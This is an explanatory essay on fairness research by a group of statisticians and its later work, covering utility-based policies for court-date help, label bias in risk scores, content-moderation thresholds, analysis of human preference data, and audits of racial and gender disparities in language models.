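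The obvious plan, offering rides where each dollar most raises the chance that a client appears in court, would spend less on Vietnamese clients than on white clients. Rides cost more for people who live far from the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away than its white residents. Using records of 22,283 cases, and assuming that rides cost $5 a mile and always get the client to court, the researchers estimated that the plan would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client on a budget of $80,000.

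Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let the policymaker put a price on that gap. The value of a policy *π* is

U(*π*) = E[*r*(*X*, *π*(*X*), *Y*)] − Σ *λ*(*g*) × |E[*c* | group *g*] − E[*c*]|.

*X* is what the office knows about a client, *π*(*X*) is the help the client gets, *Y* is whether the client appears, and *c* is the cost. The function *r* gives the value of the result. It could count appearances, or give extra weight to clients who often encounter the police and so are more likely to go to jail over a missed court date. The sum runs over groups, and *λ*(*g*) sets how much it matters if spending on group *g* differs from the average. If every *λ* is zero, only the total benefit counts, while a very large *λ* pushes the policy toward equal spending. The office looks for the highest-value policy within its budget.

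If the only choice is between a ride and no ride, and each client belongs to one group, the best policy gives rides to clients whose benefit per dollar exceeds a threshold for their group. The group argued for a single threshold in Broward County, where the objective, unlike this one, gave no weight to distribution. The group objects to using a formula such as equal error rates to set the thresholds. In a simulated population, the policy with equal false negative rates wasn't Pareto dominated. It was the best policy for someone with a particular *λ*, though not for the policymaker in the example.

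To learn what people want, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans recruited to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents imagined a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. They then chose between ways of dividing the rides. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances to give more rides to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both chose, on average, to give Black clients about half the rides, but answers varied widely within each party.

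The researchers take this variety as a reason not to impose one rule everywhere. Yet demographic parity would also require half the rides in that imagined place. Many people in the survey would choose something other than parity, but their answers give little reason to think parity would be a bad compromise there.

It also only partly answers the question of whose values should count. Like the group, Card and Smith (2020) want to judge fairness rules by their consequences, but *On Consequentialism and Fairness* focuses on the difficulties. People can disagree about how good an outcome is, what an action will lead to, and how much the distant future matters. Nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and a simple total of well-being hides inequality. Card and Smith conclude that any scale of value is "inherently contested and political."

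The utility function addresses the complaint about inequality by giving distribution its own term. The survey shows that ordinary people can express a preference about that term, but not what to do when they disagree. The researchers polled the general public, not public defender clients, and they didn't use the answers to set the policies they simulated. They picked a *λ* of 0.004 themselves. The paper mainly considers the immediate effects on clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that their approach could in theory include wider effects, but someone would still have to choose and measure them.

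In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a related objection, that algorithms require officials to state their goals in advance, which they rarely know how to do. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover their values by choosing between specific policies. The survey largely avoids this problem because it asked people to choose between specific ways of sharing out rides, not to name a *λ*. But Lindblom also warned that a preference in one decision may not hold in another, so a *λ* measured for rides would be a poor guide to bail. Narayanan adds that democratic politics is the proper place to settle such questions. A survey of 136 people could inform that debate but can't authorize a policy.

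### Learning what works while helping people

Even with an agreed objective, an office starting a new program doesn't know whom a ride would help. It could run a randomized trial first, but that would keep spending money on people who turn out not to benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead adapt bandit algorithms, which estimate who benefits while the program is running. The program assigns help to the first few clients at random, estimates how the help affects different kinds of client, computes the best policy under those estimates and applies it to the next client. It then updates the estimates and repeats.

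If the program always followed its current best guess, a few unlucky results could make it permanently abandon an option that works. It therefore needs to explore to some extent. Thompson sampling does this by drawing a set of effects at random from those that are still plausible given the data, then acting as if they were true. The upper confidence bound method uses an optimistic estimate for every option, which favors options that the program has rarely tried. Both methods explore less as evidence accumulates.

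The researchers tested these methods in 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients. The program could offer a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, and had an average budget of $5 per client. Both methods produced more value during the learning period than a conventional randomized trial and had found better policies at any given point. With *λ* at 0.004, a mild preference for equality, the upper confidence bound method spent $2.21 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average. Without the penalty, the shortfall was $3.36. Officials might not have expected such a large gap to remain when *λ* was 0.004.

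These results depend on simulated responses to rides. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a medical trial suggesting that offering rides without targeting them may not improve attendance.

### When the records measure the wrong thing

An algorithm can also be designed to predict the wrong outcome. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data record whom the police arrested, a common source of label bias. The bail rule may have the same problem. It is meant to estimate the risk of flight, but it predicts missed court dates, and some people miss court because they have no way to get there.

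Giving a model all the available data, a common approach to prediction problems, can make its predictions worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 200 residents, half of whom commit a crime every year and half of whom never do. Each year, police arrest half the offenders in the heavily policed neighborhood and a tenth of those in the other. After one year, the numbers are as follows.

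| Neighborhood | Arrest record | People | Share who are offenders | Share arrested next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | Yes | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Heavily policed | No | 150 | 33% | 17% |
| Lightly policed | Yes | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Lightly policed | No | 190 | 47% | 5% |

Among people without a record, those in the heavily policed neighborhood are less likely to be offenders, because police have already caught many of the offenders there. But they are more than three times as likely to be arrested next year, so a model that predicts arrest from both record and neighborhood will give them higher risk scores. It will also rank them above the ten people with records in the lightly policed neighborhood, all of whom are offenders.

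Adding neighborhood to a model that had used only arrest records would raise its AUC for predicting arrests from 67% to 76% but lower its AUC for predicting crime from 65% to 57.5%. Someone who checked the model only against arrest data would think it had improved.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded one, *Z* the input in question and *X* the other inputs. Suppose that, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with *Y*′ and negatively with *Y*, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is also linear in *Z*, a model without *Z* will predict *Y* at least as well, as measured by average squared error. Including *Z* spreads the predictions out and moves them in the wrong direction. However, extra information does no harm if *Y*′ differs from *Y* only by independent random noise.

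The test is hard to apply because data can show how *Z* relates to arrests, but its relation to crime usually requires an assumption. In a case study of 25,918 felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate future crime under different assumptions. Leaving out location improved the predictions if, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. Including location was better if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again. A court can't determine from the study which assumption is true.

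Their medical example, which has a better measure of the true outcome, concerns extra-care programs that choose patients by predicted cost. Cost is a poor guide to need because white patients tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that omitted past costs and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients selected with each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the smaller model's selections included more of these patients and more Black patients.

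This qualifies the group's earlier advice to use race or gender whenever doing so improves accuracy. Using them has to improve predictions of the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting data on that outcome where possible, even if only for a small sample.

### What happens in the institution

What happens to a defendant depends on more than a good objective and a good label. Narayanan's main argument is that fairness belongs to the whole system of decision-making, including officials, procedures and appeals, so looking for it in an algorithm's statistics is a category error. In Kentucky, for example, introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson that attributes this to judges in mostly white rural counties relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.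 Within a county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

The estimated benefits of the simple bail rule assume that judges follow it. This is a serious problem because, as Narayanan notes, judges often override risk scores for moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. The rule gives the youngest defendants three points for age alone, so judges might well resist it. Only a trial in working courts could show how they would respond.

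Members of the group have run a trial of a different idea in the court system. In *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (*Science Advances*), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues worked with the Santa Clara public defender to randomly assign 5,709 clients to receive either automatic text messages about upcoming court dates or none.

| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
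|---|---|---|
| Warrant for a missed court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Jail for a missed court date | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Warrants and jailings both fell by about a fifth in the trial, with one fewer person jailed for roughly every 70 who got reminders. Because the trial counted these outcomes, its results already include how judges and police responded. The trial meets Narayanan's demand for evidence about people's lives much better than a simulation can.

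But the trial tested an intervention and did not compare fairness methods. It did not use a risk score to choose who got a message, or apply an equal-error rule or a learned policy to any clients. The trial therefore gives no direct evidence that the group's way of designing algorithms works better than the constraints the group rejects.

Reminders may also make some of that design work unnecessary. Narayanan cites research showing that an agency can sometimes do more good by helping more people than by paying for better predictions of who needs help most. Text messages are cheap enough to send to every client, so nobody has to be ranked. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues similarly concede that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed court dates might keep people out of jail more simply and effectively than offering rides.

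## Where members took the approach: companies, medicine, law and language models

The group mainly studied decisions made by courts, police and hospitals. Several members have since worked on systems that sort social network posts or rate job applicants, or on language models that respond to users. Corbett-Davies brought the group's method to Facebook with few changes. Other members' later work is less closely tied to the group's ideas.

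### Content moderation and email security

Corbett-Davies was a research science manager at Facebook by March 2021, according to a company blog post he wrote with a colleague (Facebook, 2021). The post introduced *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper he had written with 15 others at the company. The paper divides questions about fairness into three levels, so that the right people in a company deal with each. Its main example is a hypothetical system that finds and removes bullying posts.

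| Level | Example of a question | Who would fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Should software remove posts before a person has looked at them? | Product leaders |
| Policy | Does the written definition of bullying cover abuse that mainly affects certain groups? | Policy staff |
| Implementation | Do the model and the human labelers strike the intended balance between errors for every group? | Engineers and those who manage the labelers |

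Measuring implementation requires an earlier decision about costs. Suppose that leaving one bullying post up is as bad as wrongly removing *k* harmless ones. As with pretrial detention, the best policy is a threshold rule, which removes a post if its probability *p* of being bullying satisfies

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

In the paper's spam example, wrongly filtering a post is ten times as bad as letting spam through. That makes *k* 0.1, and the system should filter only posts that are at least 91% likely to be spam. The threshold is the same for every group unless the company decides that errors are worse for some groups. Bakalar and colleagues want the company to make any such decision openly, at the product or policy level.

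To check a working system, Bakalar and colleagues estimate how likely a post at the cutoff is to be bullying, a measure they call the prevalence at the threshold. The model's score isn't enough, because the same score may correspond to different probabilities for different groups. They therefore take posts with scores close to the cutoff and estimate what share of them really are bullying. Low scores are much more common than high ones, so a plain average would be too low. To correct for this, they fit a line through the nearby posts, giving the closest ones the most weight, and take its value at the cutoff. If that value were 60% for posts by women and 80% for posts by men, the system would be removing women's posts on weaker evidence.

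This avoids the problem of inframarginality because a platform, unlike a researcher with police records, has a score for every case and can examine the marginal ones directly.

Bakalar and colleagues reject equal error rates partly for the reasons Goel and his collaborators had already given, and they add two that arise in content moderation. First, a group's false positive rate depends on how many obviously harmless messages its members post, such as birthday greetings, which no system would remove. Second, if a platform promised equal false negative rates, bad actors could flood it with crude harassment that the model catches easily. Their group's false negative rate would fall, and the platform would have to treat the group's other posts more leniently to make the rates equal again.

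Human labelers give no scores, only a yes or no. To infer their thresholds, the paper uses signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which a labeler forms an impression of each post and flags it if the impression is strong enough. Impressions of harmless and bullying posts follow two normal curves of equal width, as in the group's fast threshold test. Experts recheck some of the posts, which reveals the labelers' error rates, and these determine the cutoff *t* and the distance *d* between the curves:

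*t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

*d* = *t* − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

If a share *q* of the posts are bullying, the probability of bullying at the cutoff is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × exp(*d*²/2 − *td*)).

Suppose labelers wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts and miss 20% of bullying posts in each of two groups. The formula gives a threshold of 23% for a group in which 10% of posts are bullying, and 40% for a group in which 20% are. The labelers would then be applying a much stricter standard to the group that bullies less, which a comparison of error rates would not show.

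The method treats the experts' reading of the policy as the truth, so it can't detect a bias that they share. It also gives wrong results if posts fall into three clusters, such as obviously harmless, obviously abusive and ambiguous. Platforms rarely collect data on race, ethnicity or religion, and Bakalar and colleagues say this sometimes prevented an analysis.

The paper cites the group's 2017 and 2018 critiques of fairness constraints and the fast threshold test, so its connection to the group's work is clear. Much less is public about what effect that work had. Facebook wrote that its Responsible AI team had relied on "these and other approaches" for an initial set of systems, but did not name the systems or describe any effect on users. The paper's examples are hypothetical.

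Simoiu later moved away from research on discrimination. Simoiu (2020), in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, analyzed more than 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users to identify who most needs protections such as security keys, which cost money and take effort to use. A user's demographics, location, email habits and security precautions all affected the risk, although attackers seemed at first to choose targets indiscriminately. Recommending a costly precaution to people at high risk resembles the group's reasoning about diabetes tests, but it is also ordinary practice in security and medicine, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

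### Pierson on health and human feedback

Pierson is now an assistant professor of computer science at Berkeley and a core faculty member in its Computational Precision Health program, according to NISO's *Emma Pierson* page. AI2050, a research fellowship program that supports her, also lists her as an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research center at Berkeley, in its interview *Community Perspective*.

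In the interview, Pierson argues that people who care about equity should consider an AI system's purpose before trying to reduce its bias. If an insurer denies claims in bulk, she says, software that makes its notes slightly fairer will never be inherently good for equity. She would rather choose uses that help underserved people from the start. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, she and her collaborators used cell phone data to study how inequality in movement related to inequality in infections, and built a dashboard for public health departments. She also helped map where New York police were concentrated, using dashboard camera images from drivers' cars, and public defenders were interested in the results. Her AI2050 project uses language models to turn information about health equity into structured databases.

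Pierson applies the group's concern with results to the earlier decision of which problems to work on. An office can use the utility function for rides to court to rank ways of running a ride program, but not to decide whether to spend its time on rides at all. Pierson offers no formula for that decision either. She finds problems worth working on by talking with clinicians, journalists and officials.

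Her work on language models concerns preference data. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and train a model to produce more responses of the preferred kind. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) released in October 2025 and later presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, Pierson and her co-authors developed a way to find out what such data would teach a model. It has three steps:

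1. **Find the differences.** A program converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data into simpler features, then expresses each difference using about four of 32 possible features.
2. **Name them.** A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for instance as "uses emojis." A second model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit.
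3. **Estimate their effect.** A logistic regression measures how each feature relates to people's choices, after adjusting for the length of the responses.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 67%, compared with 77% for a model they trained to predict the choices without explaining them.

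| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harm | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

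The first and third rows show that developers who combine datasets may be training a model on contradictory signals. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the last row and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for that row, because three quarters of the people who supplied the Community Alignment data placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A model trained on the data could still learn to avoid sustainability when it matters.

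They then tried to repair the LMArena data by reversing the recorded choices in up to 1,000 pairs where users had most clearly chosen an unsafe response over a refusal. They used the repaired data to retrain a small reward model, which scores responses during training. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably decline. Reversing such votes also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in the site's chatbot rankings.

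An accuracy of 46% is still low, and the experiment tested a reward model rather than a finished chatbot. Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimated effects are correlations. But the repair shows that a few identifiable choices caused much of this problem.

The paper parallels the group's earlier work on label bias, because a vote for a response is an imperfect record of what a developer should want. But it is about aligning language models and doesn't test whether demographic groups fare differently under the resulting models. In the AI2050 interview, Pierson talks about inequality and health, not risks from advanced AI.

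### Nyarko on names and legal responsibility

Nyarko has been a full professor at Stanford Law School since 2024 and is an associate director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. He has developed his own research while continuing to work with the group. *Julian Nyarko, CV* (2025) lists seven papers with Goel since 2021.

His best-known study of language models, *What's in a Name?*, appeared in 2024. In the revised version, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked models for advice about a named person and changed only the name. The 14 situations included deciding how much to offer for someone's bicycle, setting a new lawyer's starting salary, and predicting someone's chance of winning a chess match or an election. Each situation had three levels of detail, which made 42 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names that Americans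 strongly associate with Black or white men or women, for 168,000 responses.

They asked for numbers because an earlier audit had found no racial or gender bias, perhaps because its yes-or-no answers were too coarse a measure. In most situations, names associated with white men got the most favorable answers and names associated with Black women got the least favorable. The main tests used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and other models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave similar results.

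Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the bicycle's estimated value or the lawyer's previous salary, removed the gap in most situations, while a description without a number sometimes narrowed it and sometimes widened it. This suggests that the models used names to fill in missing information, and it gives companies with a suitable number an easy partial remedy.

The audit measures the effect of a name, which is related to race but distinct from it. Salinas and colleagues therefore connect their results to disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that burdens one group more than another without a sound justification. An audit alone can't establish whether any one of the gaps meets that definition, because that would depend on the reason for the gap.

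Nyarko next looked for the source of such biases inside a model. In *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked for artificial neurons that became active only when a prompt involved a racial minority, and switched them off. This technique, called pruning, reduced bias without making the model behave much more strangely. But the benefit fell quickly when they tried to make the pruning work across different uses. According to Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable*, a fix based on financial decisions did not necessarily work for hiring or for buying and selling.

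Ma and colleagues conclude that the law should place responsibility on companies that deploy a model for a particular purpose, such as an online store that uses OpenAI's models to recommend products. Nyarko told the law school there are also good reasons to hold developers accountable for some harms.

The experiment doesn't fully support the legal conclusion. Pruning is only one way to change a model, and its failure to generalize doesn't show that developers couldn't reduce bias widely through training. A store that uses a model over the internet could audit the system, rewrite its prompts or stop using it, but only the developer could prune the model's neurons. The case for making deployers run audits is stronger, because they know what they are asking the model to do.

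Both studies evaluate a system by its decisions in a particular setting, as the group usually does. They don't estimate risks or compare policies by their value, so they are further from the group's core method than the Facebook paper is.

### Gaebler on hiring

Gaebler joined New York University's Stern School of Business as an assistant professor in September 2026. According to NYU Stern's *Johann D. Gaebler* page, his research spans "responsible AI and alignment", and he works on making AI systems safer and more trustworthy. The page doesn't give his views on the risks of AI or how to govern it.

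His main published work on language models is a hiring audit with Goel, the law professor Aziz Huq and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint in 2024, uses applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each model received a job description, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview, then wrote a summary and rated the applicant from 1 to 5.

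The team began with the adverse impact ratio, which compares the shares of two groups that pass a screening. A New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish such ratios, but doesn't require them to act on a disparity. With GPT-3.5, the ratio depended on the passing score. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants if a pass required a 5, less often if it required a 4, and almost equally often if it required a 3. The estimates were imprecise, and even a precise ratio couldn't separate bias from real differences between applicants.

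Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. Under Gaebler's earlier framework for prosecutors, researchers had to estimate this kind of comparison from records, using strong assumptions, but with a language model they can run the experiment directly.

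The final version covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral available in July 2024. The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates slightly above white ones. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest passing scores. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

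Removing names, pronouns and colleges made little difference to the adverse impact ratios. A simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and gender from the blinded files about as well as before. An audit that changes only names could therefore miss that a system penalizes people for the way they speak or the jobs they have held.

The audit also didn't test whether highly rated applicants would make good teachers. This is a large omission by the group's own standard, since a hiring tool whose ratings don't depend on applicants' names could still favor weak teachers.

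Salinas and colleagues had found that models disadvantaged Black people and women, while this audit found a slight preference for them. The tasks were very different. Salinas and colleagues asked models for a number, often giving them little information, and Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating based on a full application. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference came from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior, including to correct bias. If so, developers can shift a model's behavior across a range of prompts, which is a reason to be cautious about Nyarko's argument that deployers should be mainly responsible.

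Both sets of results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and employers in late 2026 have much newer ones. More recent audits have had mixed results. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate, and had six small, freely downloadable models rate how well the job suited each candidate. Advertisements with words like "competitive" and "dominant" lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete separation). Advertisements that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-white candidates' scores, with larger effects of between 0.65 and 0.76.

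Those prompts stated each candidate's race or gender outright, and a follow-up test found that the label caused most of the effect. Real applications seldom include such a label, and the effect may be much smaller when only names differ. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects comparable to those of race and gender, so an employer would have to audit the exact procedure it planned to use.
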